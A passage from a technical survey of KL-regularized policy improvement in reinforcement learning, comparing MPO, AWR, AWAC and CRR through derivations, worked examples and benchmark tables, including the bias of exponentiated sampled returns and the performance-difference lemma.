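Suppose the batch contains one state and the critic values four sampled actions at 1, 1.5, 2 and 4. With β = 1, the last action would get 79% of the weight, and the divergence from equal weights would be 0.66. The limit of 0.1 requires a β of about 2.75, which gives weights of 0.15, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.45. If all four values were ten times larger, β would be about 27.5 and the weights would be the same.

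The second limit restricts KL(π_old‖π_θ), the divergence of the old policy from the fitted one. It is needed because the E-step limit constrains only the weights on a few sampled actions, and a network fitted to them can still change a lot elsewhere. The second limit is derived from a prior over the network's parameters, centred on their current values, and the name "maximum a posteriori" refers to that prior. For normally distributed policies, Abdolmaleki and colleagues set separate limits of 0.1 for the mean and 0.0001 for the covariance, so that the policy can move quickly and still explore.

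The E-step improves a single decision and assumes that the old policy makes all later ones, but this is enough to improve a whole sequence. If, from every state, using q for the first decision is at least as good as using the old policy, then using q for the second decision as well cannot lower the value, and the same holds for every later decision. Abdolmaleki and colleagues use this argument to show that q is at least as good as the old policy. They also prove that the combined objective never decreases for a version of the algorithm with small enough gradient steps. Both results assume exact Q-values, which the practical algorithm does not have.

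MPO takes the states from the buffer as given and optimizes only the action probabilities, whereas relative entropy policy search also optimizes how often the policy visits each state. MPO's optimization is less complete, but it lets MPO use the critic to compare many actions in the same state, which reduces the variance of the estimates. Relative entropy policy search also lacks MPO's second limit, which applies to the fitted network. *Non-parametric Policy Search with Limited Information Loss* (2017) relates relative entropy policy search to natural policy gradients, which limit an approximation of the same divergence. Peters and colleagues had already pointed out that this approximation holds only for small steps. Their method, relative entropy policy search, permits larger steps because it limits the divergence itself.

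### Experiments with MPO

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested MPO on 18 simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run, and kept its optimization settings fixed. On average, MPO needed fewer than 1,000 trajectories, or about a million time steps, to reach its best performance. PPO took roughly ten times as long on several tasks. On an obstacle course for a two-legged walker, MPO matched PPO's final performance after about 70,000 trajectories, while PPO needed about a million.

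Much of this advantage probably comes from the critic and the reuse of old data. PPO learns only from recent trajectories, and the other methods with a critic were also far more data-efficient than PPO on the control tasks. Ablations of MPO better show what its update contributes. Replacing the KL limit with an entropy bonus worked well only when the bonus was tuned for each task. In that variant, estimating the policy gradient from one sampled action instead of several gave the worst results of any method that reused old data. Fitting a parametric q instead of reweighting samples slowed learning but only slightly reduced final performance.

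The team also tested MPO on five Atari games without changing the KL limits. MPO scored higher than DQN, a standard value-learning method, on Pong and Tennis. It scored lower on Breakout, Boxing and Q*bert, where it reached 10,317 against DQN's 13,117. The team presented these results as a proof of concept.

Later that year, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) simplified the algorithm in *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* and ran it on 31 tasks with one set of hyperparameters. They sampled 20 actions per state and collected data with a single process, whereas earlier work on the obstacle courses had used between 32 and 128. Without a KL limit on the fitted policy, training a humanoid to stand became unstable, and final performance was considerably lower. On one of the obstacle courses, performance suffered when the KL limit on the mean was loose, and learning slowed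 when it was very tight.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues also replaced the exponential weights with weights based only on each action's rank, and the two versions performed about equally well. They still recommend the exponential because its temperature is easy to optimize. The comparison is small, but it suggests that the exact shape of the weights matters less in practice than controlling the size of each update.

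### The effect of a moving reference

If the rewards are fixed and the fit is exact, the effect of replacing the reference each round is easy to calculate. The first round gives a policy proportional to μ(a) exp(r(a)/β). The second round uses this policy as its reference and multiplies by exp(r(a)/β) again. After k rounds,

π_k(a) ∝ μ(a) exp(k r(a)/β)

This is the target policy for the original μ at temperature β/k. In the three-action example with β = 1, the policies are as follows.

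| Rounds | Policy | Expected reward | KL from previous policy | KL from original μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.700 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.323 | 0.323 |
| 2 | 0.037, 0.163, 0.801 | 1.764 | 0.179 | 0.915 |
| 3 | 0.006, 0.069, 0.925 | 1.919 | 0.064 | 1.290 |
| 5 | 0.000, 0.010, 0.990 | 1.990 | 0.008 | 1.548 |

The steps get smaller, but the distance from the original policy keeps growing toward 1.609, its value for a policy that always takes the third action. If every round had kept the original μ as its reference, the second round would have returned the same policy as the first. The KL term in these methods therefore limits each step but doesn't keep the final policy close to the starting one.

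A hard limit like MPO's makes the policy deterministic in fewer rounds, because the temperature falls as the policy concentrates on the best action. With ε = 0.1 and an exact fit, the probability of the best action rises from 0.20 to 0.37, 0.57, 0.77 and 0.93 over four rounds. In the fifth round the limit no longer binds, and the policy takes the best action every time.

In a task with several steps, the Q-values change as the policy improves, so the exponent contains a sum over all rounds of each round's Q-value divided by that round's temperature. Peters and colleagues write their update in a similar additive form, in which each round adds an advantage-like term, divided by the temperature, to the log-probability of an action. The influence of the starting policy is also lost in reward-weighted regression. The convergence theorem holds for any initial policy that gives every action some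 probability, so the starting policy affects how long learning takes but not the value it reaches.

With finite samples, this drift can end at a suboptimal action, because the policy may become nearly deterministic before it has sampled the best one available. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* describes a KL limit on the fit as a way to postpone this collapse, not prevent it. For normal distributions, the paper counters the collapse by updating the mean and the covariance separately, each with the other held at its old value.

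A one-dimensional example shows why this helps. Let the old policy have mean 0 and variance 1, let the Q-value be −(a − 3)²/2, and let β = 4. The weighted actions have mean 0.6 and variance 0.8, so an ordinary fit reduces exploration while the policy is still far from the optimum at 3. The separate update uses the variance around the old mean, which is 0.8 + 0.6² = 1.16, so exploration increases. In tests on two 10-dimensional functions, the separate updates found the optimum from a small initial variance, while the ordinary fit converged too early.

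## Past data as reference: AWR, AWAC and CRR

AWR, AWAC and CRR penalize departures from the behaviour policy that produced the recorded data, whereas reward-weighted regression and MPO penalize departures from the current policy. The data may come from earlier versions of the policy, human demonstrators, random movements or a mixture of these. The behaviour policy's action probabilities are usually unknown, and AWR, AWAC and CRR never estimate them.

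They can do without these probabilities because of the way they fit the network. The target policy is μ(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/β)/Z(s), and fitting a network to it by forward KL means maximizing

Σₐ π*(a|s) log π_θ(a|s) = (1/Z(s)) Σₐ μ(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/β) log π_θ(a|s)

The sum on the right is an average over actions drawn from μ. The recorded actions were drawn from μ, so averaging over them estimates the sum without a formula for μ. The warehouse robot calculation worked this way, using eight trips to the left and two to the right but no model of how the robot chose. All three methods also drop the factor 1/Z(s), which leaves weighted maximum likelihood with weights exp(A/β).

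Nair and colleagues point out that reverse KL, by contrast, requires a learned model of the behaviour policy, because it contains the term log μ(a|s) for actions sampled from the fitted policy.

AWR, AWAC and CRR can train the policy only on recorded actions, whereas MPO can sample new actions and use the critic to estimate their values. When the dataset is fixed, this restriction is also a safeguard, because the data contain no evidence about untried actions and the critic may greatly overestimate their values.

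### AWR: a replay buffer and a value baseline

AWR keeps the simplicity of reward-weighted regression but reuses old data. Peng and colleagues train it in rounds.

1. The current policy acts for about 2,000 time steps. The system adds the results to a replay buffer that holds the 50,000 most recent steps.
2. A value network learns by ordinary regression to predict the recorded returns from the state alone. Raw returns vary a lot from one attempt to the next, so the system blends the observed rewards with the previous value network's predictions, a technique called TD(λ).
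3. The system subtracts the predicted value from each return to get an advantage A, then computes exp(A/β). The temperature β is 0.05 in every experiment, and a cap limits each weight to 20.
4. The policy network takes 1,000 gradient steps of weighted maximum likelihood on records drawn evenly from the buffer.

The cap prevents a few huge weights from destabilizing training. At β = 0.05, it also makes the weighting close to a yes/no filter, unless the advantages are very small. An advantage of 0.15 already reaches the cap, while an advantage of −0.15 gets a weight of 0.05.

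The buffer holds 25 rounds of data, so the reference is a mixture of the last 25 policies. In any one state, each of them counts in proportion to how often it visited that state:

μ(a|s) = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ(s) πᵢ(a|s) / Σⱼ wⱼ dⱼ(s)

Here wᵢ is policy i's share of the buffer and dᵢ(s) is how often it visits state s. Suppose the buffer holds equal numbers of trips from two policies. The older one reaches the fork on every trip and goes right 20% of the time. The newer one reaches the fork on one trip in four and goes right 80% of the time. The reference probability of going right is (0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8)/1.25 = 0.32, much closer to the older policy's 20%. A past policy therefore has little influence on the policy being trained in states that the past policy rarely visited. The value network learns the same kind of weighted average of the policies' values, so one network can serve for the whole mixture.

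The size of the buffer controls how fast the reference changes. Each round replaces 4% of a 50,000-step buffer but 0.4% of a 500,000-step one. When Peng and colleagues varied the size from 5,000 to 500,000 steps, small buffers made training unstable, possibly because of overfitting, and large ones made it steadier but slower. A slowly changing reference also slows the policy, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference.

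Peng and colleagues tested AWR on simulated control tasks, with five training runs per task. The table gives the average final returns for AWR, reward-weighted regression, PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic), a widely used method that trains a critic on old data.

| Task | Reward-weighted regression | PPO | SAC | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 181 | 1,161 | 5,909 | 5,067 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,400 | 4,920 | 9,297 | 9,136 |
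| Hopper | 605 | 1,391 | 2,769 | 3,405 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 695 | 8,048 | 4,996 |
| Walker2d | 406 | 2,617 | 5,805 | 5,813 |

AWR roughly matched SAC on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and beat it on Hopper. It scored somewhat lower than SAC on Ant and far lower on Humanoid, the hardest task, and it generally needed more data. MPO is missing from the comparison because Peng and colleagues could not reproduce its published results.

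AWR and reward-weighted regression both use the exponential, so the large gap between them must come from AWR's other changes, including the value baseline and the reuse of old data. A version of AWR that learned only from the latest policy's data did noticeably worse. Reward-weighted regression did better on some tasks that involved imitating motion-capture recordings. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on three dog gaits and did at least as well as PPO. On two humanoid stunts, however, it scored 0.05 or less, while AWR scored 0.77 and 0.78.

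AWR can also learn from a fixed dataset, which replaces the buffer. Peng and colleagues tested this on a million time steps per task from policies trained with SAC. AWR matched or exceeded those policies and performed about as well as BCQ and BEAR, two more complicated algorithms designed for fixed data. The test was favourable because each dataset came from a single trained policy and contained few of the random or conflicting actions found in mixed data.

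With a fixed dataset, the reference policy and the recorded returns stay the same between rounds. AWR's target policy therefore also stays the same, one improvement step from the behaviour policy. Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, trace this kind of weighted imitation in deep learning to MARWIL, a very similar 2018 method tested on robot soccer and multiplayer battle games.

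### AWAC: from offline data to live practice

Nair and colleagues wanted a robot to start from existing data and then keep improving through practice. They tested earlier methods on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker trajectories. They found a different problem with each kind of method.

AWR learned about ten times more slowly than methods with a critic. It evaluates a recorded action mainly by what happened afterwards on that attempt. Suppose one trip through the warehouse reaches a junction and then a dead end, while another starts elsewhere, passes the same junction and finds the parcel. AWR gives the first trip's opening moves a low return. A critic learns from the second trip that the junction is valuable, and the Bellman equation carries that value back to the first trip's opening moves. Nair and colleagues describe this as stitching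 good trajectories together.

SAC gained almost nothing from the prior data, even though it has a critic. The critic's training targets depend on its value estimates for the actions that the current policy would take next. If the data contain no such actions, these estimates can be badly wrong. The policy then moves toward the overestimated actions, and the errors feed into the next round of targets.

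BEAR avoids this by fitting a model of the behaviour policy and keeping the learned policy close to it. It started well but improved very slowly once online training began. Nair and colleagues found that the behaviour model fitted the buffer less and less well as new data arrived, which could explain the slow progress.

AWAC combines a critic with weighted maximum likelihood, so it needs no behaviour model.

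1. The system loads the prior data into a replay buffer.
2. It trains the critic on recorded transitions with the Bellman equation, valuing each next state by an action that the current policy would take there.
3. It estimates each recorded action's advantage over the current policy, weights the action by exp(A/β) and fits the policy to the weighted record.
4. After a set number of offline updates, the policy starts to act. Its new trajectories go into the same buffer, and steps 2 and 3 continue unchanged.

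The reference is therefore all the data in the buffer, while the advantages are those of the current policy. The two can be combined because the closed form holds for any values A(s,a), whichever policy they describe. This also allows repeated improvement on fixed data, since the advantages change as the policy improves. The critic still evaluates actions from the current policy, but the weighted fit keeps most of them close to recorded actions.

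AWAC's main tests used a simulated five-fingered hand that received a reward only for completing the task. Each task came with 25 human demonstrations and 500 trajectories from a policy trained to imitate them. A policy that imitated all of this data succeeded 76% of the time at turning a pen, never at opening a door and 1% of the time at moving a ball to a target. After fine-tuning, AWAC's success rates were 98%, 95% and 54%. It solved the pen task after 120,000 steps, or about 20 minutes of practice. Reaching 54% on the ball task took 4 million steps, or about 11 hours at the same speed. Most of the other methods made little progress on the door and ball tasks in the time allowed.

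AWAC did less well with offline training alone. Nair and colleagues also tested it on 12 datasets from D4RL, a public collection for offline reinforcement learning in which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. After offline training, AWAC averaged 45 and BEAR averaged 46, with BEAR ahead on eight datasets. Another 500,000 steps of practice raised AWAC's average to 74. BEAR did not improve with practice, and its scores often fell.

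With initial data from a random policy, practice raised the Hopper score from 9.6 to 62.8, but the Walker2D score only from 5.1 to 11.7. In a separate simulated test, where a robot arm had to push an object to a target after training on 500 random trajectories, AWAC learned faster during practice than the alternatives.

Nair and colleagues then ran AWAC on three physical robots. A three-fingered claw had to turn a valve by 180 degrees, an arm had to hook a drawer and slide it open, and a four-fingered hand mounted on an arm had to reposition an object. Each robot had 10 to 19 demonstrations, plus 50 to 500 trajectories from a policy trained by imitation. The robots reset themselves between attempts, so nobody had to supervise them. Because physical trials take so long, AWAC was compared with fewer methods than in simulation: plain imitation and two versions of SAC. AWAC started about as well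 as the best of these and improved steadily on all three robots, while the others improved slowly or not at all.

Exponential weights correct the choice of action within a state but not how often each state appears in the buffer. Suppose the prior data show one way of doing a task and the robot discovers a better one during practice. Most of the buffer still comes from the old way, so most of AWAC's updates are on states that the improved policy will never visit.

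### CRR: a critic and a choice of filter

Wang and colleagues developed CRR at the same time as AWAC, but for purely offline learning, in which the policy trains without interacting with the environment. They regard AWAC's formulation as equivalent to the exponential version of CRR, and Nair and colleagues also describe the two policy updates as equivalent. The methods differ mainly in their critics and in how they are used.

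1. CRR draws a batch of transitions from the fixed dataset.
2. It samples four actions from the current policy in each state. The advantage of the recorded action is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of the four samples.
3. It computes a weight for the recorded action. The exponential version uses exp(A/β) with β = 1 and a cap of 20. The binary version uses the yes/no filter instead.
4. It fits the policy by weighted maximum likelihood and updates the critic with the Bellman equation. The critic predicts a distribution of returns instead of a single average.

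With only four samples, the average can be too low by chance, which lets poor actions through the filter. A stricter version, "binary max", subtracts the highest of the four Q-values instead.

The derivation in Wang and colleagues' paper has a misprinted sign. The printed objective adds β times the KL divergence from the behaviour policy to the expected Q-value. Maximizing that sum would reward the policy for moving away from the data, and the best policy would take a single action in each state. The stated solution, proportional to μ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β), is correct if the KL term is subtracted. The appendix sets a limit on the divergence instead, which gives the correct formula.

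Wang and colleagues also prove that, in small problems where the critic is exact for the environment as the dataset represents it, neither version of CRR takes an action missing from the data and no round lowers any Q-value. For the exponential version, the proof about Q-values assumes a hard KL limit in every state, so the temperature varies from state to state.

The experiments keep β fixed at 1, which means a round can lower the return. Suppose two actions are equally common in the data and worth 2 and 0. The target policy takes the first action 88% of the time. If the policy improves in later states and the second action's value rises to 1.9, the next target takes the first action only 52% of the time. With these new values, the expected return in that state falls from 1.988 to 1.952. The loss is small because the target moves back toward the data only when the actions' values are close.

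### Exponential weights and the binary filter

The binary filter also has a target policy, which is the behaviour policy restricted to actions whose value is above the current policy's average, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. This target is not the solution to the KL-penalized problem.

However, a capped exponential turns into the binary filter as β approaches zero, because the weight reaches the cap for every positive advantage and falls to nearly zero for every negative one.

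Wang and colleagues compared the versions on simulated tasks with three training runs each. The table shows some of the average scores, with plain imitation for comparison.

| Task | Imitation | Exponential | Binary | Binary max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 386 | 664 | 860 | 858 |
| Walker Stand | 386 | 797 | 881 | 929 |
| Manipulator Insert Ball | 385 | 625 | 654 | 636 |
| Humanoid Run | 382 | 586 | 412 | 226 |
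| Humanoid Corridor | 220 | 918 | 484 | 245 |
| Rodent Gaps | 463 | 957 | 492 | 392 |
| Rodent Two Tap | 325 | 543 | 615 | 588 |

The binary filters did better on simple tasks such as swinging up a pole, and the exponential did much better on most tasks with a humanoid body. Wang and colleagues suggest that a simple task needs few examples, so discarding mediocre ones is worthwhile. On Humanoid Run, one binary filter kept only 10% to 12% of the recorded actions and the stricter one kept 2% to 5%, which may be too few to learn a complicated movement. This explanation fits the scores, but no experiment varied only the amount of accepted data.

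These scores are somewhat optimistic as estimates of offline performance. For each run, Wang and colleagues tested saved policies in the simulator and reported the best score. A user who can't test policies in the environment would not know which one to keep. All the CRR scores also include an extra test-time step that uses the critic to choose among actions proposed by the policy.

The filters depend on the critic, and its errors can grow during training. As the policy improves, fewer recorded actions should beat it, but Wang and colleagues found that the stricter filter accepted more actions as performance rose. They think a better policy raises the critic's training targets, which inflates the estimated values of recorded actions, including poor ones. CRR then copies more bad actions late in training.

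Evidence on the temperature β is mixed. Wang and colleagues tried several values on a few tasks and found little difference. Grigsby and Qi, who combined elements of AWAC and CRR, ran nine versions of the exponential filter on three D4RL tasks and found that a version's rank on one task hardly predicted its rank on the others. One version came first on Walker2D with a score of 4,509 and last on Hopper with 26. Grigsby and Qi therefore used the binary filter in their remaining experiments.

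The individual scores are more encouraging than that conclusion. The nine versions differed in temperature and in how they transformed the advantages. The three that only clipped extreme advantages finished in the top five on every task, and most of the failures came from versions that normalized or otherwise rescaled the advantages. Even so, the clipped versions' scores on HalfCheetah ranged from 6,109 to 10,280. Differences in reward scale may explain part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues, since the effect of a fixed β depends on the size of the rewards.

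Grigsby and Qi also studied what happens when good data are rare. Their hardest dataset with expert examples had 100,000 expert steps among almost 7 million, so a random batch of 1,024 steps would contain about 15 of them. In typical tasks, the critic gave more than half of recorded actions a negative advantage, and in some cases up to 90%, so most of each batch contributed little or nothing to the policy. Many other advantages were so close to zero that noise in the estimate could determine their sign.

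Their remedy was to sample examples for the policy update in proportion to the latest advantage estimates, while still training the critic on uniformly sampled data. With this change, the method learned expert-level policies in benchmark tasks even when expert actions were outnumbered nearly 65 to 1. Weighted training can therefore work with a very large amount of bad data if the critic identifies the good examples and the sampling draws them often enough.

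### The five methods compared

The table lists the choices that separate the five methods in their original experiments.

| Method | Reference policy | Quantity in the exponent | Temperature β | Actions used to fit the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression | Current policy | Immediate reward | Re-estimated every round | Actions taken by the current policy |
| MPO | Current policy | Critic's Q-value for the current policy | Adjusted to meet a KL limit | New samples from the current policy |
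| AWR | Mixture of past policies in the buffer | Recorded return minus the mixture's average value | Fixed at 0.05 | Recorded actions |
| AWAC | All data in the buffer, both prior and new | Critic's advantage for the current policy | Fixed at 0.3 or 1 | Recorded actions |
| CRR (exponential) | Source of the fixed dataset | Critic's advantage for the current policy | Fixed at 1 | Recorded actions |

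The last two columns are connected because both depend on how many actions are available in each state. MPO can sample many actions in the same state, so it can estimate Z(s) and adjust β until the divergence meets its limit. A dataset with continuous states usually contains one action per state, which is too few to estimate Z(s) or the divergence state by state. Nair and colleagues note that adapting β in AWAC would require access to the behaviour policy, which the method avoids modelling. A constant β is simpler but may need a new value for each kind of task. AWAC used 0.3 for the hand tasks and 1 for locomotion.

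*Learning to Fold* and *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* show that exponential weighting was still in use in 2026, though separately from the complete algorithms of 2019 and 2020. The benchmark results above are from 2019 to 2021, so they do not show how AWAC or CRR would rank against the best offline methods of 2026.

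## Returns, Q-values and advantages in the exponent

The closed-form solution has an expected return in its exponent. In practice, the only available substitute may be the return of a single attempt, or the values from a critic that describe a policy other than the reference. Using either in place of the expected return changes the target policy.

### Sampled returns and the two-armed bandit

Wang and colleagues use a two-armed bandit, a task with one state and two actions, to show the effect of sampled returns. The first arm gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 0.5. The second always gives 0.9. Two thirds of the recorded pulls are of the first arm, and the rest are of the second.

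Suppose each recorded pull gets the weight exp(R/β), where R is what that pull paid. Subtracting the average value of the data from R first would rescale all the weights equally. Half of the first arm's pulls have weight 1 and the other half have weight exp(1/β), so the arm's total weight is (1/3)(1 + exp(1/β)) per recorded pull. The second arm's total is (1/3) exp(0.9/β). Dividing the first by the second gives

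exp(−0.9/β) + exp(0.1/β)

This ratio reaches its minimum of about 1.38 where exp(1/β) = 9, at β ≈ 0.46. The fitted policy therefore pulls the worse arm at least about 58% of the time at every temperature.

| β | Probability of the worse arm, sampled returns | Probability of the worse arm, exact Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
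| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.0007 |

Even with exact Q-values, the policy favours the better arm only when the temperature β is below 0.58. At β = 1, the penalty for leaving the data is large enough that the policy still pulls the worse arm more than half the time. But lowering β with exact Q-values moves the policy toward the better arm, whereas with sampled returns it eventually moves the policy toward the worse one. Below β ≈ 0.14, training on sampled returns does worse than plain imitation, which pulls the worse arm 67% of the time.

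Whether sampled returns favour the worse arm at every temperature depends on how the data are split between the arms. If both arms had equally many pulls, sampled returns would favour the better arm for β above 0.14 and the worse arm for β below it. For any split, they favour the worse arm once β is small enough.

AWR's cap on the weights changes the outcome, but the better arm still doesn't win. At AWR's temperature of 0.05, the first arm's lucky pulls and all of the second arm's pulls reach the cap of 20, so the two arms tie. Wang and colleagues find the same tie for a yes/no filter based on returns.

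The cause is that the mean of an exponential exceeds the exponential of the mean, a case of Jensen's inequality. Averaging exp(R/β) over an arm's pulls has the same effect as putting the following value in the exponent:

C(a) = β log E[exp(R/β)]

C(a) equals the average return if the return is certain and exceeds it otherwise. For normally distributed returns, the excess is the variance divided by 2β, so a standard deviation of 0.3 adds 0.09 to an action's value at β = 0.5 and 0.9 at β = 0.05. For the bandit's first arm, C is 0.62 at β = 1, 0.86 at β = 0.2 and 0.93 at β = 0.1, which exceeds the certain payoff of 0.9. As β approaches zero, C approaches the arm's highest possible payoff. More data would not correct this, because the weights converge to the wrong value.

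### Averaging before exponentiating

A critic trained by regression estimates the average return, so the exponential is applied after averaging, as the derivation requires. AWR's derivation also requires this, but its algorithm uses the return from a single recorded attempt instead of the average. Peng and colleagues report that these raw returns give somewhat worse results than TD(λ) estimates, which combine observed rewards with predictions.

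How much this blending helps depends on when the randomness occurs. At the warehouse fork from the first section, the robot finds out only on its second step whether the right aisle has a parcel. An estimate that combines the first reward with an accurate prediction of the rest is 6, the exact Q-value, while one that also uses the observed second reward is 15 or −3. In the bandit, the first reward is already random, so no prediction of later rewards can remove that randomness. The program has to average over repeated pulls of the same arm, or over similar actions in similar states.

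When Wang and colleagues replaced the critic's estimate for the recorded action in CRR with 5-step returns, performance fell. They think the recorded steps probably came from policies very different from the current one, so the returns reflect those policies instead. The test used the strictest yes/no filter, not exponential weights. The result is evidence against long sampled returns in offline learning, but it doesn't measure the bias in the bandit example.

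### Success by luck

In the inference view of policy search, this bias amounts to crediting actions for lucky outcomes, as with the warehouse robot's parcel trips. At β = 0.5, the first arm's reward was 1 in 88% of its successes, although it is 1 in only half of all pulls. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general effect, in which the inferred transition probabilities are skewed toward favourable outcomes. The resulting policy would suit an environment where such outcomes are more likely than they really are.

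Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives what this does to tasks with several steps. With β = 1 and no discounting, exact inference gives

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

where s′ is the next state. The ordinary Bellman equation has E[V(s′)] in place of the last term. One excellent outcome can dominate the average of the exponentials even if the other outcomes are likely and terrible, so Levine calls the resulting behaviour risk-seeking. If each action has only one possible next state, the logarithm and the exponential cancel and the two equations agree.

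MPO's derivation avoids the problem by holding the transition probabilities at their real values. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) reaches a similar equation by moving the average over next states outside the logarithm. By Jensen's inequality, the result is a lower bound on the original expression, and it no longer contains the risk-seeking term.

### Whose value is in the exponent

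With luck removed, an action's value still depends on how the robot will act afterwards. Three assumptions about this are in use, and they give different values in a task with two decisions. At the first junction, the robot can pick up a parcel worth 1 and finish, or go on to a second junction, where one aisle is empty and the other has a parcel worth 4. The reference policy goes on half the time, and at the second junction it takes the empty aisle 90% of the time. There is no discounting, the KL penalty has β = 1, and the environment is deterministic.

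The second junction is the last decision, so all three answers agree there. The target policy takes the full aisle with probability 0.1e⁴/(0.9 + 0.1e⁴) = 0.86. The three answers differ on the value of going on.

- The reference policy's Q-value is 0.1 × 4 = 0.40. This is the value in AWR's derivation.
- The current policy's Q-value is 0.86 × 4 = 3.43, once the policy has learned to take the full aisle. AWAC and CRR use this value while keeping the data as the reference.
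- The soft value is 1.85, which is 3.43 minus the KL penalty of 1.58 that the robot will pay at the second junction.

The soft value comes from applying the one-state solution at every state, starting from the last decision. The best score available in a state is β log Z, so that becomes the value of arriving there:

V(s) = β log Σₐ μ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β), with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

As β approaches zero, V(s) approaches the highest Q-value among the actions μ takes, and the equations become the usual ones for an optimal policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that economists call this logarithm of summed exponentials McFadden's social surplus function, where it appears in models of how people choose among a few options.

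| Value in the exponent at the first junction | Value of going on | Probability of going on | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalties at both junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy at both junctions) | – | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Reference policy's Q-value | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1.86 | 1.26 |
| Current policy's Q-value | 3.43 | 0.92 | 3.24 | 1.37 |
| Soft value | 1.85 | 0.70 | 2.71 | 1.51 |

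Only the soft value maximizes reward minus penalties over the whole sequence. The reference policy's Q-value even makes the robot less likely to go on, because that policy usually chooses badly at the second junction. The current policy's Q-value makes going on look too attractive, because it omits the penalty for the next departure from the data. Using the current policy's Q-value also gives the highest expected reward, but whether that is desirable depends on the reason for the penalty. If the value of the full aisle is based on a few unreliable records, penalizing the second departure is sensible.

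Abdolmaleki and colleagues start from the full sequential problem and define a Q-value that subtracts future KL penalties. But each round of MPO begins with the new distribution q equal to the current policy, so those penalties are zero and they can use the ordinary Q-value instead. They call this a partial E-step because it optimizes only one decision, and they rely on repeated rounds to complete the optimization.

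Repeating the improvement step helps less when the exponent always contains the same behaviour policy's values. In *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023) call methods that improve once on those values one-step methods, including AWR. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, can need a number of rounds that grows with the number of states and actions, so a single round usually misses the best policy. Even so, one-step methods sometimes match multi-step ones in experiments. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that stopping after one round acts as regularization, like ending supervised training early. They also prove that, under restrictive assumptions, a one-step method gives the same policy as a multi-step method that lowers the critic's values for unfamiliar actions.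 The proof requires a particular critic loss and regularization strength, and practical versions of the two methods can behave differently.

Sampled returns work unexpectedly well in the two-junction task. Among the recorded trips that go on, 90% return 0 and 10% return 4, so their average weight is 0.9 + 0.1e⁴ = 6.36, or exp(1.85). Weighting by sampled returns therefore gives the soft solution, given enough data and no cap on the weights. The parcel trips succeeded because the robot later chose the right aisle, and a policy can learn to repeat that choice. Exponentiating sampled returns gives the same credit to success that came from chance, which is wrong because a policy can't learn to repeat luck. This is consistent with Levine's analysis, in which exact inference solves the regularized problem when the environment is deterministic. Text generation is close to this case because appending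 a token has only one possible result.

### The performance-difference lemma

The one-state derivation takes the states as given, but a new policy also changes which states come up. At β = 1, the solution that uses the reference policy's Q-values reaches the second junction 35% of the time instead of 50%. A result known as the performance-difference lemma accounts for this exactly. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, credit it to Kakade and Langford. If V(π) is the expected return of π from the start of the task, then

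V(π) − V(μ) = Σₛ d_π(s) Σₐ π(a|s) A_μ(s,a)

Here d_π(s) is the expected number of times π visits state s, with later visits discounted, and A_μ is the advantage over μ.

The proof follows one trajectory under π. Each action's advantage is the expected reward plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current state, with both values taken under μ. Summing the discounted advantages along the trajectory cancels every value except the starting state's, leaving the return of π minus the value of μ at that state.

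In the two-junction task, one action at the first junction is 0.30 above the reference average of 0.70 and the other is 0.30 below it. At β = 1, the expected advantage there is 0.65 × 0.30 − 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.09. At the second junction, which the robot reaches 35% of the time, it is 3.43 − 0.40 = 3.03. The total is 0.09 + 0.35 × 3.03, or about 1.16, which is the rise from 0.70 to 1.86.

The factor d_π(s) is awkward because we can't know which states a policy will visit before running it. Schulman and colleagues replace it with d_μ(s), which measures how often the old policy visits each state, and Peng and colleagues do the same for AWR. This approximation predicts the return correctly for very small policy changes and gets worse as the new policy moves further from the old one.

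| β | Probability of going on | Probability of the full aisle at the second junction | Return predicted from the old visits | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.793 | 0.791 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 2.30 | 1.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.997 | 2.66 | 1.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 2.80 | 1.01 |

As β falls, the predicted return keeps rising, but the actual return peaks and then drops. The policy learns to act very well at the second junction but almost stops going there.

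### Improvement at any step size

Every row of that table beats the reference policy's 0.70. In general, if the advantages over μ are exact, the target policy does at least as well as μ, however far it moves from μ and however much the states it visits change. The one-state inequality makes its expected advantage at least β KL(π*‖μ) in every state, and the lemma sums these expected advantages, weighted by the numbers of visits, which can't be negative. The argument needs no approximation of d_π.

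Schulman and colleagues state that a policy performs at least as well as the old one if its expected advantage is nonnegative in every state. This includes the policy that always takes the action with the highest advantage. Abdolmaleki and colleagues prove a stronger result for the target policy. Its return is at least as high as the old policy's even after subtracting the KL penalties for all later steps. In the two-junction task at β = 1, this penalized return is 1.26.

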